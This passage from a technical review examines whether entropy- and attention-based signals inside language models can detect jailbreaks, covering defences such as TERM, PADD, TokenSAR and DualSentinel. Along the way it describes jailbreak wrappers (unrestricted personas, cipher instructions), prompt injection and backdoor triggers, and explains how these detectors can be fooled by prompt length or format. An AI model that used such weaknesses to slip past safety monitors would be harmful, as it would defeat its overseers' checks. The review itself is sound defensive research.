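The cipher results also call for some caution, because the three main models blocked 0% of cipher attacks without a defence, whereas the nine further models blocked between 91% and 99%. Dang and colleagues also tested two weakened versions of TERM on Llama-3.1-8B. Both had little effect on the average, yet blocked 99% of cipher attacks. It is unclear why the undefended model scored 0%. If its true score were 99%, its average would be 52.29% instead of 38.14%, and TERM's improvement would be about a quarter smaller,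 though still large.

### Does the defence depend on entropy?

A defence can block attacks even if its trigger carries no information about harm, as a model that refuses every prompt would. TERM's low over-refusal rates rule out blanket refusal, but they don't show that entropy makes it selective. Dang and colleagues removed one component at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, which helps narrow down the source of the selectivity.

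| Version | Attacks blocked | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full TERM | 97.00% | 1.43% |
| Without the prompt baseline | 93.71% | 77.83% |
| Without accumulation over time | 94.00% | 83.40% |
| Without scaling of the deviation | 40.86% | 4.63% |
| Without negative multipliers | 41.71% | 3.30% |

Over-refusal increases without the baseline, which supports the researchers' view that absolute attention entropy is not a reliable risk signal. They model a prompt's entropy as a fixed offset, which depends on its style, language and length, plus changes during generation. Subtracting the baseline cancels the offset, provided the offset and the changes are in fact additive.

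None of the experiments replaces entropy with a constant or random signal, which would be the most direct test of whether entropy matters. But the version without a baseline probably comes close to a constant signal. If the baseline is zero, the deviation is the current entropy minus the margin, which is positive unless attention is extremely concentrated. If the deviation stays roughly steady, its scaled value starts at 3.54 and falls towards 1, well above the threshold of 0.3. The activation is then practically 1 at every step, so TERM reverses the layer's update for every token of every answer, whatever the user asked.

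On this reading, always reversing the update blocks 93.71% of attacks without using entropy. Full TERM blocks only 3.29 points more, out of a total improvement of 58.86 points. Entropy would then mainly serve to switch the intervention off often enough for harmless questions to get proper answers.

That could still be valuable if entropy kept the intervention off for harmless prompts, but another experiment suggests that it doesn't. Dang and colleagues kept measuring entropy at layer 12 but moved the intervention to other layers. Over-refusal on XSTest was 1.20% when they intervened at layer 12 and 98.80% when they intervened at layer 32, the last layer. Since the entropy signal came from the same layer in both cases, it must have triggered the intervention at some point on nearly all the harmless questions. The low over-refusal at layer 12 may mean only that a model can tolerate occasional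 interference there, while interference at the last layer immediately affects the next word.

A random signal that is active equally often might therefore work as well as entropy. Replaying TERM's activations from one prompt on another would test this. If the defence still blocked about 97% of attacks with little over-refusal, the timing of the entropy changes would not matter. If over-refusal rose sharply or many attacks got through, that would be good evidence that entropy matters.

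The intervention's effect appears to depend on the update it modifies. Dang and colleagues found that similar values of Cₜ could move the hidden state towards refusal or away from it. On average, the intervention moved it towards refusal for one family of jailbreaks and away from refusal for XSTest questions. TERM uses entropy to set how strongly it changes the update, and the direction depends on the update itself. Some of TERM's selectivity may therefore come from information the layer has already computed.

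Two other results are hard to reconcile with the table. First, all eight window sizes for calculating the baseline, from the last 2 tokens of the prompt to the last 256, gave exactly 99.00% blocked attacks and 1.20% over-refusal in a smaller test. Either a very rough baseline is enough or the setting had no effect in that experiment. Second, lowering ρ from 0.5 to 0.3 raised over-refusal on XSTest only from 1.20% to 2.40%. Setting ρ to zero is the natural way to remove accumulation, but a jump to 83.40% at zero would be surprising, so the version of TERM without accumulation may differ from the full one in some other way.

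### Harmful requests and mathematics problems

Dang and colleagues measured how well attention entropy separated harmful requests from harmless prompts at each layer, and used the results to choose which layer to monitor. The harmful requests came from the standard collections AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless prompts came from GSM8K. In nine models, the best layers reached an AUROC close to 1.0. These layers were mostly in the first half of the network or around the middle.

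Harmful requests are easy to separate from GSM8K problems. A typical GSM8K problem might describe a baker who sells 12 loaves on weekdays and twice as many on Saturdays, and ask how many she sells in a week. A typical harmful request might be a single sentence asking for a guide to breaking into a house. The two differ in topic, sentence form, length and number of digits, and a program that flagged every prompt without a number would also separate them well. We therefore can't tell from a near-perfect AUROC whether entropy responds to harm or to one of these surface features.

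In a better comparison in the appendix, Dang and colleagues kept the same harmful prompts but replaced GSM8K with Harmless Instructions, a set of ordinary requests. AUROC fell in many layers, often to around 0.5 or below. In Llama-3.1-8B, separation from AdvBench declined through the intermediate layers and recovered in later ones. TERM monitors this model at an intermediate layer, 12 or 14 of 32. In Qwen3-14B, AUROC for a third set of harmful prompts, from JailbreakBench, stayed below 0.5 over a large part of the network, which means the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was reversed there.

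The harmful prompts and the models stayed the same, so the drop must come from the change in harmless prompts. Much of the near-perfect separation was evidently a difference between mathematics problems and instructions. Some layers still separated the harmful prompts from Harmless Instructions, so there may be a real signal in certain models. But this comparison doesn't match the prompts for length or topic, and someone who picks the best of 30 or 40 layers will find some separation by chance. *What Intermediate Layers Know* reports a similar problem with prediction entropy, which separates prompts less well when the harmless ones come from JailbreakBench, where many resemble harmful ones.

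The GSM8K comparison also affected the defence's design because Dang and colleagues chose which layers to monitor from regions that separated the datasets well. A layer that distinguishes instructions from mathematics problems well may not be the best one for distinguishing a jailbreak from a harmless question about the same subject.

### Detecting jailbreaks without intervening

The best evidence for attention entropy comes from an experiment in which Dang and colleagues only monitored the models. Each of the three main models received 650 jailbreak prompts and 550 harmless prompts from XSTest and OKTest, and generated up to 32 tokens, with step 1 coming before the model had written anything. For each signal, they set an alarm threshold on training data so that at most 5% of the harmless prompts would trigger it. They then used separate data to measure recall, the share of jailbreaks that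 triggered an alarm.

| Signal | Recall by step 1 | By step 4 | By step 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention entropy | 36.00% | 45.52% | 75.10% |
| TERM's accumulated signal, direction aligned | 41.76% | 64.86% | 77.29% |
| Size of the deviation from the baseline | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.38% |

By step 32, plain attention entropy had flagged three quarters of the jailbreaks, compared with 16.00% for prediction entropy. It also flagged 5.09% of the harmless prompts, close to the intended limit. These harmless prompts are hard negatives, chosen because they resemble harmful requests, so alarming vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the result.

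This seems to conflict with the claim that absolute entropy is unreliable, but the training data also determined, for each model, whether high or low entropy should trigger the alarm, so the detector could fail on new attacks or new harmless prompts that reverse the pattern. By the end, the baseline had raised recall only from 75.10% to 77.29%, though it helped TERM's signal detect jailbreaks earlier.

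The direction matters even more for TERM's accumulated signal. The defence intervenes more strongly when the signal is high, which happens when attention becomes more spread out than in the prompt. When Dang and colleagues used high values as the alarm, recall was near zero throughout, and it reached 77.29% only in the version with an aligned direction. This suggests that many jailbreaks stood out because attention became more concentrated than in the prompt, the opposite of the change that strengthens the defence's intervention. If the signal doesn't work as an alarm in the direction the defence uses, it is hard to see how detecting jailbreaks could explain the defence's success.

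XSTest and OKTest are also easier to distinguish from jailbreaks than from plain harmful requests, because they mostly contain direct questions, whereas many jailbreaks place a request inside a persona, a story or a code. Entropy may be responding to this difference in format. A fairer comparison would pair a role-play jailbreak with the same role-play requesting a bread recipe, and a cipher attack with a harmless question in the same cipher. If entropy also flagged the harmless versions, it would be detecting the format rather than the harmful request.

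Prompt length could also explain the separation, despite the normalisation. The monitoring experiment counts attention only to the most recent 128 tokens. In a short question, this window includes the first token, which often acts as an attention sink, but in a long jailbreak the first token can fall outside it. In the earlier example, a head gives the first token 80% of its weight and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others. Its normalised entropy is 0.31 with the first token included and 1 without it. Real heads are less regular, and the researchers did not match the prompts for length, so we don't know how much of the separation comes from length.

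The results may also depend on how the prompts end. At step 1, TERM's signal compares the last 8 tokens of the prompt with the last 16, so its recall of 41.76% reflects how attention changes over a few words at the end. Prompts within a jailbreak family often share a template. When they do, 100 prompts from one family may test little more than how that one template ends. The researchers kept identical prompts and identical requests in the same part of the data, but a shared template could still appear in both training and test data.

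After step 1, the measurements also include the model's own answer. A model that starts to refuse is processing different text from one that starts to write a recipe, so part of the later increase in recall may reflect how the model responded. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026), a study of models that process several images, compares attention entropy over the answer tokens of safe and unsafe responses. It does not divide entropy by log n, so differences in sequence length could contribute to any gap it finds. Entropy over answer tokens might help detect an unsafe answer, but it is weaker evidence about the prompt.

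Dang and colleagues specify that a positive label means the prompt came from a jailbreak dataset, not that the answer was harmful. They also note that harmless generation can produce sustained entropy changes, and they describe Cₜ as a control signal rather than a label of harmfulness. None of their experiments compares users with different intentions.

### Where attention goes and how it changes

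Other detectors use attention without relying mainly on its entropy. Bao, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PADD*, run each prompt through a model twice, once as it is and once after an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They average the attention weights over all heads and layers, discard the weights on the added instruction and rescale the rest. If q is the last token's attention distribution without the instruction and r is the distribution with it, the first part of their score is

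K = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / rᵢ)

K measures how much the last token's attention moves. The second part, called P here, is the average absolute change in normalised entropy over all positions in the prompt. The detector flags a prompt when K/P is high, meaning that the last token's attention moves a lot while the overall spread hardly changes. Bao and colleagues reason that attention on a harmless prompt adapts smoothly to the instruction, whereas attention on a successful jailbreak stays fixed on a few harmful tokens but reacts unstably at the last position.

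The earlier example of weights that shift from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 shows why K and P can differ. Bao and colleagues rescale the weights by applying softmax again, which turns 0.7 into 0.38 and each 0.1 into 0.21. K is then 0.10, although the entropy is unchanged. The rescaling also flattens the distribution, raising its normalised entropy from 0.68 to 0.97. Entropy can then vary only slightly, which may be one reason why P contributes less than K.

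Across four models, the detector reduced average attack success from 18.8–44.5% to 0.4–3.0%, while wrongly rejecting at most 5.2% of harmless prompts. Removing the change in entropy (P) raised average attack success across the models from 1.8% to 3.2%, while removing the measure of where the last token's attention went (K) raised it to 11.6%. Most of the useful information therefore came from K, and the change in entropy contributed little.

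Bao and colleagues also ran a kind of control that is missing for TERM. They replaced the safety instruction with the string "####", and average attack success rose to 21.4%, so adding arbitrary text is evidently not enough. However, the instruction runs to several lines, so the control changes length as well as meaning. Unrelated text of the same length would be a better test.

The test counts a prompt as adversarial only if it makes the particular model produce harmful output, which limits what the results can show about intent. By this rule, only 1,994 of the 8,000 test cases were adversarial, although 6,400 came from attack methods. A request for a poison recipe counts as benign for any model that refuses it. The detector's task is therefore to predict whether a model's safeguards will fail, which may be more useful to a company than detecting intent but is a different task. The best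 threshold also varied widely, from 23 for Qwen-3-8B to 262 for Vicuna-13B, so it needs recalibration for each model.

The harmless prompts written for calibration had a similar range of lengths to the adversarial ones, which makes length a less likely explanation for the threshold. However, 250 of the 400 harmless test prompts came from XSTest, whose questions are too short to match long jailbreaks in length.

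*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares average attention maps for harmless prompts and jailbreaks in three models. It finds consistent changes in particular places rather than a general disruption of attention. Such changes could leave entropy the same, as in the example above, or change it in ways that averaging over a whole layer would hide. The comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

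*Attention Tracker* avoids some of this averaging by selecting the heads that attend less to the original instruction during a prompt injection. In Qwen-2, the heads with the largest differences were consistent across three datasets, one of which the researchers had generated to select the heads. This suggests that the selected heads respond to more than one dataset's wording. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* tests whether the heads and the alarm threshold transfer to AI agents, and proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a trained linear classifier.

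The method is less suited to detecting harmful requests from users. In a prompt injection, the developer usually knows which text is the instruction and which is outside material, so it is clear where attention should go. In a jailbreak, the user writes both the request and its disguise, and a detector would first have to separate the two. The person who gave the original instruction is also usually the victim of a prompt injection, so even a perfect injection detector would not show whether the user intends harm.

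In a forum post, *Zero-Shot Alignment*, a hobbyist describes a method that compares two attention mechanisms instead of measuring attention entropy. It adds a small module with two attention heads to Microsoft's language model Phi-2. One head makes tokens compete for attention in the usual way, while the other scores each token independently. The module treats strong disagreement between the heads as a sign of danger. The hobbyist claims that this works even with random, untrained weights, but gives only a handful of examples and no systematic comparison with harmless prompts. The hobbyist also acknowledges that the module changes the text whose processing it is supposed to measure. The method is at most an idea for an experiment.

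## Does prediction entropy inside the model identify jailbreaks?

Prediction entropy at the middle layers separates harmful requests from everyday harmless ones fairly well, but it fails when the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. The measurements suggest that it responds to surface features such as a prompt's opening words and length.

The main evidence comes from *What Intermediate Layers Know*, a paper by Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues for ECML-PKDD, a machine-learning conference in September 2026. In the monitoring experiment for TERM, prediction entropy had flagged only 16% of jailbreaks. Nikolenko and colleagues looked for a signal deeper inside the model and in how entropy changes from one token to the next. Two other research groups measured the certainty of the model's answer, but differed on whether high or low uncertainty was the warning sign.

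### The logit lens

The logit lens reads a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's, using the model's own output matrix. *TriLens* (2026), which uses the technique to detect false statements by models, credits it to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The standard version first applies the model's final normalisation step to the hidden state h:

p = softmax(W · Norm(h))

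Here W is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does for attention weights. The prediction entropy at that layer is the Shannon entropy of p.

Normalisation matters because softmax is sensitive to scale. With a vocabulary of three words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83 nats. Multiplying every score by ten lowers the entropy to 0.0005 nats without changing the order of the words. The formula in *What Intermediate Layers Know* leaves out the normalisation. If the experiments also left it out, the entropies partly reflect the length of the hidden-state vector, which grows with depth and can be extreme at the first token and at full stops.

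Even with normalisation, the logit lens is only approximate. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, explains that early layers often produce unrelated continuations and that later layers can overwrite the leading word. Information the model uses later may also not appear among the top words. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge these distortions and suggest a lens fine-tuned for the layer being examined.

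### Levels and trends

Nikolenko and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B. For each prompt, they calculated entropy at every token except the last, in eight evenly spaced layers. This requires one pass through the model and no trained classifier. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Most of the harmless ones came from UltraChat, a collection of everyday requests to an assistant, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Each comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

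AdvBench and HarmBench mostly contain undisguised harmful requests, although the paper describes its subject as jailbreaks. The Llama and Gemma versions are base models that had not yet been trained to refuse requests, so any signal in them is unlikely to come from a conflict between the prompt and safety training. The researchers also did not check whether any prompt led to a harmful answer, so the study is about detecting certain requests, not successful jailbreaks.

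The study compares two kinds of score. Static features, such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation, summarise the entropies regardless of their order. Trend features describe whether entropy tends to rise or fall over the prompt.

Suppose the entropies at five successive tokens are 6.0, 5.1, 5.4, 3.2 and 2.8 nats. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / all pairs

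The five values form ten pairs. Entropy rises in one pair, from 5.1 to 5.4, and falls in the other nine, so τ = (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8. Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the tokens' positions and the ranks of their entropies, is −0.9. Monotonicity, as defined in the main text, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the direction associated with harm. If that direction is downward, three of the four steps count and monotonicity is 0.75. Reversing the order of the five values would change τ to +0.8 but leave the mean, maximum and standard deviation the same.

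Harm was associated with a downward direction in Llama and Qwen and an upward direction in Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues estimated the direction for each model on separate data and then kept it fixed. The method needs no trained classifier, but it needs some labelled examples to determine which direction indicates harm. The reversal in Gemma rules out the simple account that harmful prompts make every model steadily more certain.

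### Results with everyday prompts

The table shows AUROC averaged over six dataset pairs, each matching one of three harmful datasets with either UltraChat or WildJailbreak. All values come from a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

| Feature | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.801 | 0.762 | 0.800 |
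| Mean entropy | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.842 |
| Standard deviation of entropy | 0.638 | 0.939 | 0.585 |

Monotonicity does very well on Llama and Qwen, scoring 0.999 and 1.000 respectively on WildJailbreak versus AdvBench. Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ score lower but are more consistent across models. The researchers conclude that static features carry little signal and that the useful information is in the trend.

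That conclusion is too strong. Static features sometimes do well, but the best one differs between models. On Qwen, the standard deviation is practically as good as monotonicity, and on Gemma the maximum beats all three trend features. Mean entropy also varies widely by model. When only UltraChat and AdvBench are compared, it scores 0.889 on Qwen, 0.669 on Llama and 0.617 on Gemma. At the last layer measured, averaged over all six combinations, it reaches 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen. That variation still counts in favour of the trend features, since someone with a new model would not know in advance which static feature to use.

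The static values come from the paper's appendix, where no AUROC is below 0.5. Kendall's τ at Gemma's last layer has an AUROC of 0.458 in the main text but 0.553 in the appendix. The appendix apparently uses the better direction for each comparison, which makes weak features look somewhat better than they are but can't account for values above 0.9.

The claim that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers is also only partly right. For Kendall's τ on Gemma, AUROC falls sharply, from 0.796 at the main layer to 0.458 at the last. But for monotonicity on Qwen, it falls only from 0.941 to 0.929. On Llama, the AUROC for monotonicity reaches 0.931 at layer 4 of 32 and stays between 0.926 and 0.947 up to layer 26. A signal that appears so early and changes so little could come from a simple property of the text.

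### Opening words, vocabulary and length

The appendix also reports the average entropy over only the first three tokens. At the main layer, this scores 0.773 on Llama, 0.920 on Qwen and 0.819 on Gemma. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so these entropies depend only on the first three tokens. A prompt that begins "Write a tutorial" gets the same three values whether it goes on to ask about baking bread or making a bomb. Since three tokens rarely reveal a harmful aim, the datasets must differ in how their prompts begin. For example, a dataset of mostly commands would be easy to distinguish from one with many questions.

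The results for layer 0 suggest that vocabulary matters too. Maximum entropy at this layer scores 0.930 on Llama, 0.819 on Qwen and 0.742 on Gemma. If layer 0 refers to the initial vectors, before any attention, each token's entropy depends only on which token it is, so the maximum shows only whether the prompt contains a token with unusually high entropy. If layer 0 refers to the output of the first layer, the model has combined information from different tokens only once. In either case, the model has done little of the processing that could identify the prompt's purpose.

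Prompt length also affects this maximum. Suppose 5% of tokens have especially high entropy at layer 0. A prompt of 12 tokens then has a 46% chance of containing at least one, and a prompt of 100 tokens has a 99.4% chance. The maximum would separate short prompts from long ones even if they used the same vocabulary.

Length may also explain the strong results for monotonicity, because the paper defines this feature in two ways. The main text counts steps, as in the example above. The appendix describes upward changes relative to total variation, which appears to mean the sum of all rises divided by the sum of all rises and falls. In the five-token example, the rises add up to 0.3 and the falls to 3.5, so this version gives 0.3 / 3.8 = 0.08.

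One of the paper's examples indicates that the experiments used the appendix version. The prompt "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials" has a τ of −0.673 on Llama. This equals −37/55, and 55 is the number of pairs among 11 entropies. A prompt of 12 tokens, including a full stop, would have 11 entropies. The paper reports a monotonicity of 0.297, but a share of the ten steps between 11 entropies would have to be a multiple of 0.1.

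The appendix version depends on only two quantities, the change in entropy from the first value to the last and the total variation V, which is the sum of the sizes of all the steps:

m = 1/2 + (H_last − H_first) / (2V)

Every additional token adds to V, so m moves towards 0.5 in longer prompts. If entropy falls by 4 nats from start to finish, m is 0.37 when V is 15 and 0.49 when V is 150. For Llama and Qwen, a low m indicates harm, so the shorter prompt looks more harmful even though entropy falls by the same amount in both.

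Kendall's τ can behave similarly. The beginning of a sentence is usually harder to predict than the rest, for both readers and models. If entropy falls steadily over ten tokens, τ is −1. If another 90 tokens follow, all with lower entropy than the first ten but with no trend of their own, τ over all 100 is only −0.19.

We don't know how much of the separation comes from length, because the researchers did not match the prompts for it. They left comparisons with simple baselines based on length, vocabulary and topic to future work. A detector that counts tokens would take minutes to build, and until someone compares the trend features with one, their AUROC of 0.941 is weak evidence that they detect harmful intent.

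### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Nikolenko and colleagues ran a more demanding test using the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench as hard negatives. Besides the email about login credentials, these include requests to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and to write a fictional biography of an identity thief. Average AUROC for monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348 on Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma. The models, layers, harmful datasets and direction of the score stayed the same.

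| Harmful dataset | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HarmBench | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

Most of these scores are reversed. For StrongREJECT on Llama, the harmless prompt gets the more harmful score in 91% of pairs. Reversing the score would fix that comparison but ruin the ones with UltraChat and WildJailbreak. Choosing the right direction requires knowing what kind of harmless prompts to expect, so the reversed signal is of no practical use.

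The researchers correctly conclude that the signal reflects the structure of prompts, not whether their meaning is harmful. They attribute the drop to overlap between the two groups, since many of the harmless prompts deal with sensitive subjects. But overlap only pulls AUROC towards 0.5. This fits the AdvBench results but not an AUROC of 0.09, which requires a large and consistent difference in the wrong direction.

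Prompt length could produce such a difference. The JailbreakBench examples in the paper are single short sentences. If StrongREJECT's requests tend to be longer, the harmless prompts would get the more extreme scores and look more harmful. AdvBench also consists mostly of short instructions, which would explain why its results are close to chance. This explanation is untested, but counting the tokens in each dataset could check it.

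Nikolenko and colleagues defend the method by arguing that people mostly send an assistant routine requests, so the result does not imply more false alarms in typical use. They describe the score as relative to a chosen set of harmless prompts, not as an absolute detector. This defence is reasonable to the extent that UltraChat resembles real traffic. But if the score detects short commands, it may also flag "Write a poem about autumn". The defence also does little to address false alarms for people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, such as a hospital worker who has to dispose of medical waste.

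### Uncertainty in the model's answer

In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) measured the model's uncertainty in the first ten tokens of its answer. They reasoned that a safety-trained model is confident when it answers an ordinary question or refuses a harmful one, but less confident when a jailbreak pushes it into an answer its training discouraged.

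Their score, TokenSAR, is a weighted average of how surprising each chosen token was:

TokenSAR = Σᵢ rᵢ · (−log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token it chose. The weight rᵢ depends on how much the sentence's meaning changes when the token is removed, as measured by the similarity of averaged word vectors, and the weights add up to 1. TokenSAR is related to prediction entropy, but it ignores how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, its surprise is 0.69 nats. The entropy is also 0.69 nats if a single other token has the remaining probability, but 4.15 nats if a thousand tokens share it equally.

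The table shows the average score for the middle half of each group of 50 prompts.

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful request | Jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

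In the first four models, jailbreaks have much higher TokenSAR scores than the other prompts. Plain harmful requests score about the same as harmless ones, so TokenSAR does not detect harmful content. The method failed on Vicuna, which has little safety training, catching only a third of the jailbreaks. On Falcon3, none of the attacks succeeded, so there were no jailbroken answers to detect.

Rubenbauer and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the third quartile of the harmless prompts, so a quarter of them trigger it by design. On Llama 3 8B, the detector flagged all 50 jailbreaks with a precision of 0.72, or about 19 false alarms among the other 100 prompts. Llama Guard 3 1B, a model trained to recognise harmful text, flagged half of the jailbreaks, but it is designed for longer answers and was given only ten tokens.

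The threshold may not work for other harmless prompts. For Llama 3 8B, the 50 harmless prompts gave a threshold of 0.21. The researchers also scored prompts from a larger collection of 2,000, counting those that the model did not refuse as harmless. The middle half of their scores averaged 0.24, so about half or more of these prompts would probably have been flagged. Some may have been harmful requests that the model answered, so the exact false-alarm rate is uncertain.

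For each model, all 50 jailbreaks used the same wrapper around different requests. The wrapper for most models combined a persona without restrictions, random insertions of colour names, an instruction to communicate in "Cipher Code", and a list of forbidden words that included "as" and "it". Any of these could make the start of an answer less predictable. The DeepSeek results suggest that the wrapper affected the scores. At least half of its answers to jailbreaks had the same score to two decimal places, probably because they began with the same ten tokens whatever the request was. As with TERM, the tests included no harmless requests in the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone may explain the high scores.

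Detectors based on the wording of answers have a similar problem. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined a detector that uses word frequencies and found that it relied on phrases such as "start by" and "here are". It was detecting the style of instructions, which harmless text such as a recipe also has.

### Unusually certain answers

Low uncertainty can also be a warning sign. In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that force a model to output a particular text, such as a link to a malicious website. The attacker either uses prompt injection or plants a backdoor, which is a hidden pattern learned in training and activated by a trigger in the input. Once the attack takes effect, the model copies a fixed text and predicts every token with near certainty. Pang and colleagues call this period of low and stable prediction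 entropy an "Entropy Lull".

DualSentinel calculates entropy over the 20 most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. It needs only these probabilities, which many commercial services provide, and not the model's hidden states. It checks whether entropy averages at most 0.01 over the last five tokens, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the most probable token. The average also has to stay stable from step to step. If both conditions hold for six steps in a row, or until a shorter answer ends, DualSentinel stops the model and runs a second check.

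The second check is necessary because harmless text can also cause lulls, for example when a model writes a common phrase. Pang and colleagues found that using only one check raised false alarms on more than 14% of harmless prompts. For the second check, DualSentinel runs the model again with an added instruction to rephrase the original request creatively. A harmless request should now produce different, less predictable text, whereas a trigger or injected command is still present and should produce the same lull.

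In the main tests on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models, DualSentinel detected 96% to 99% of attacks on average. Its average false positive rate was 4% to 6% in three of the four combinations of model family and dataset, and 13% in the fourth. These figures do not support the description of false positives as "near-zero" in the preprint's abstract. The published abstract claims only that DualSentinel had the lowest false positive rate among the methods compared.

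TokenSAR and DualSentinel look for opposite signals because they target different attacks. A jailbreak usually leaves the wording of the answer to the model, while the attacks DualSentinel focuses on dictate the wording. An Entropy Lull indicates only that the model is following a fixed text, and that text can be harmless.

Ordinary refusals may therefore be difficult for DualSentinel. One of the texts Pang and colleagues forced models to produce was an AI assistant's standard apology for being unable to follow the instruction. Safety-trained models write very similar sentences when they decline a harmful request, and can do so with just as little uncertainty. In the TokenSAR experiments, Llama 2's answers to plain harmful requests had an average uncertainty score of only 0.01. If a model also refuses the rephrased request, DualSentinel could wrongly flag the refusal as an attack. The reported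 false alarm rates don't measure how often this would happen, because the harmless test prompts were general instructions and news articles to summarise, which rarely lead to refusals.

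## Does the spread of hidden states reveal harmful requests?

Hidden states contain information that separates many harmful requests from harmless ones. Most of it seems to lie in the direction that harmful requests shift the hidden state, rather than in how widely the state's values spread. Plain variance can miss such a shift almost completely. None of the studies discussed here reports a direct test of plain hidden-state variance as a detector of harmful requests, so the evidence comes from related measures.

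### How variance can miss a strong signal

Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 independent entries, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 for harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the distribution is the same but shifted 4 units along one fixed direction.

A detector that knows this direction can project each hidden state onto it, which means measuring how far the vector extends that way. The projection averages 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones, with a variance of 1 in both groups. The difference between a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one therefore has a mean of 4 and a variance of 2. It is positive with probability

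AUROC = Φ(4 / √2) = Φ(2.83) ≈ 0.998

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

As explained earlier, variance across entries mostly measures a vector's length. If the mean entry stays near zero, ranking prompts by variance is practically the same as ranking them by squared length. For harmless prompts, the squared length has a mean of 4,096 and a variance of 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. For harmful prompts, the shift adds 4² = 16 to the mean and raises the variance to 8,192 + 4 × 16 = 8,256. With so many entries, both distributions are close to normal, so

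AUROC ≈ Φ(16 / √(8,192 + 8,256)) = Φ(0.125) ≈ 0.55

Both detectors receive the same signal, but squared length also adds up the noise from 4,095 irrelevant directions. The shift would have to be about 19.5 units, not 4, for squared length to reach an AUROC of 0.998. If the shift raised every entry by the same amount, the variance across entries would not change, because variance is calculated after subtracting the mean.

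The variance across prompts would not reveal the shift either, because adding the same vector to the hidden state of every harmful prompt moves the average of those states but leaves the distances between them unchanged.

This comparison somewhat favours the direction, because a researcher must first estimate it from labelled prompts, which variance does not need. If the estimate is the difference between the averages of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, sampling noise adds a random vector about 9 units long to the true shift of 4, and the expected AUROC falls to about 0.87. With 1,000 prompts in each group, it is about 0.99. Both are well above the 0.55 for variance, which is close to useless.

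Real hidden states also violate the assumptions, because their entries are correlated and massive activations can be far larger than the others. The calculation is relevant only if harmful requests shift hidden states in a few consistent directions. If they made hidden states more scattered instead, variance could be the better measure.

### Do different kinds of harm share a direction?

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each kind of harm, such as employment scams, weapons or racial hate. They compared the probes' weight vectors using effective rank and found that the vectors mostly point in the same direction.

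Effective rank counts how many perpendicular directions are needed to account for most of a set of vectors. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds these directions and orders them by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. If σₖ² is the amount along the k-th direction, the effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

Here τ is a chosen share, which Shah and colleagues call the energy. At τ = 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. The pattern was similar in Qwen2-7B, but only at lower energies.

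If all 55 vectors had the same length and every pair formed the same angle, that angle would have to be about 18° or less for the effective rank to be 1 at this energy. But longer vectors contribute more to the total energy. For example, with the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.3), the first direction accounts for 2 / 2.09 of the total, or 96%, so the effective rank is 1 even though the third vector is perpendicular to the others. A few kinds of harm could therefore have their own directions without changing the effective rank.

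The harmless prompts might also have made the probes look alike. Each probe was trained on only 10 harmful prompts of one kind and 10 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. If all 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts, as the description suggests, anything peculiar to those prompts would push every probe in the same direction. The shared direction might then partly reflect how a prompt differs from those ten rather than how harmful it is. The probes were also much less accurate on unfamiliar datasets.

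The shared direction affects the model's behavior. When Shah and colleagues pushed hidden states away from it, the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, fell from 94% to 50%. But the direction doesn't contain all the information about harm. When they removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained new probes, the new probes still classified prompts accurately.

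Effective rank here describes the spread of the probes, not of the hidden states, so a value of 1 means that the probes agree on a direction. It doesn't show whether harmful prompts produce unusually high or low variance. If anything, the probes' agreement makes the calculation above more relevant.

### Harm and ordinary variation

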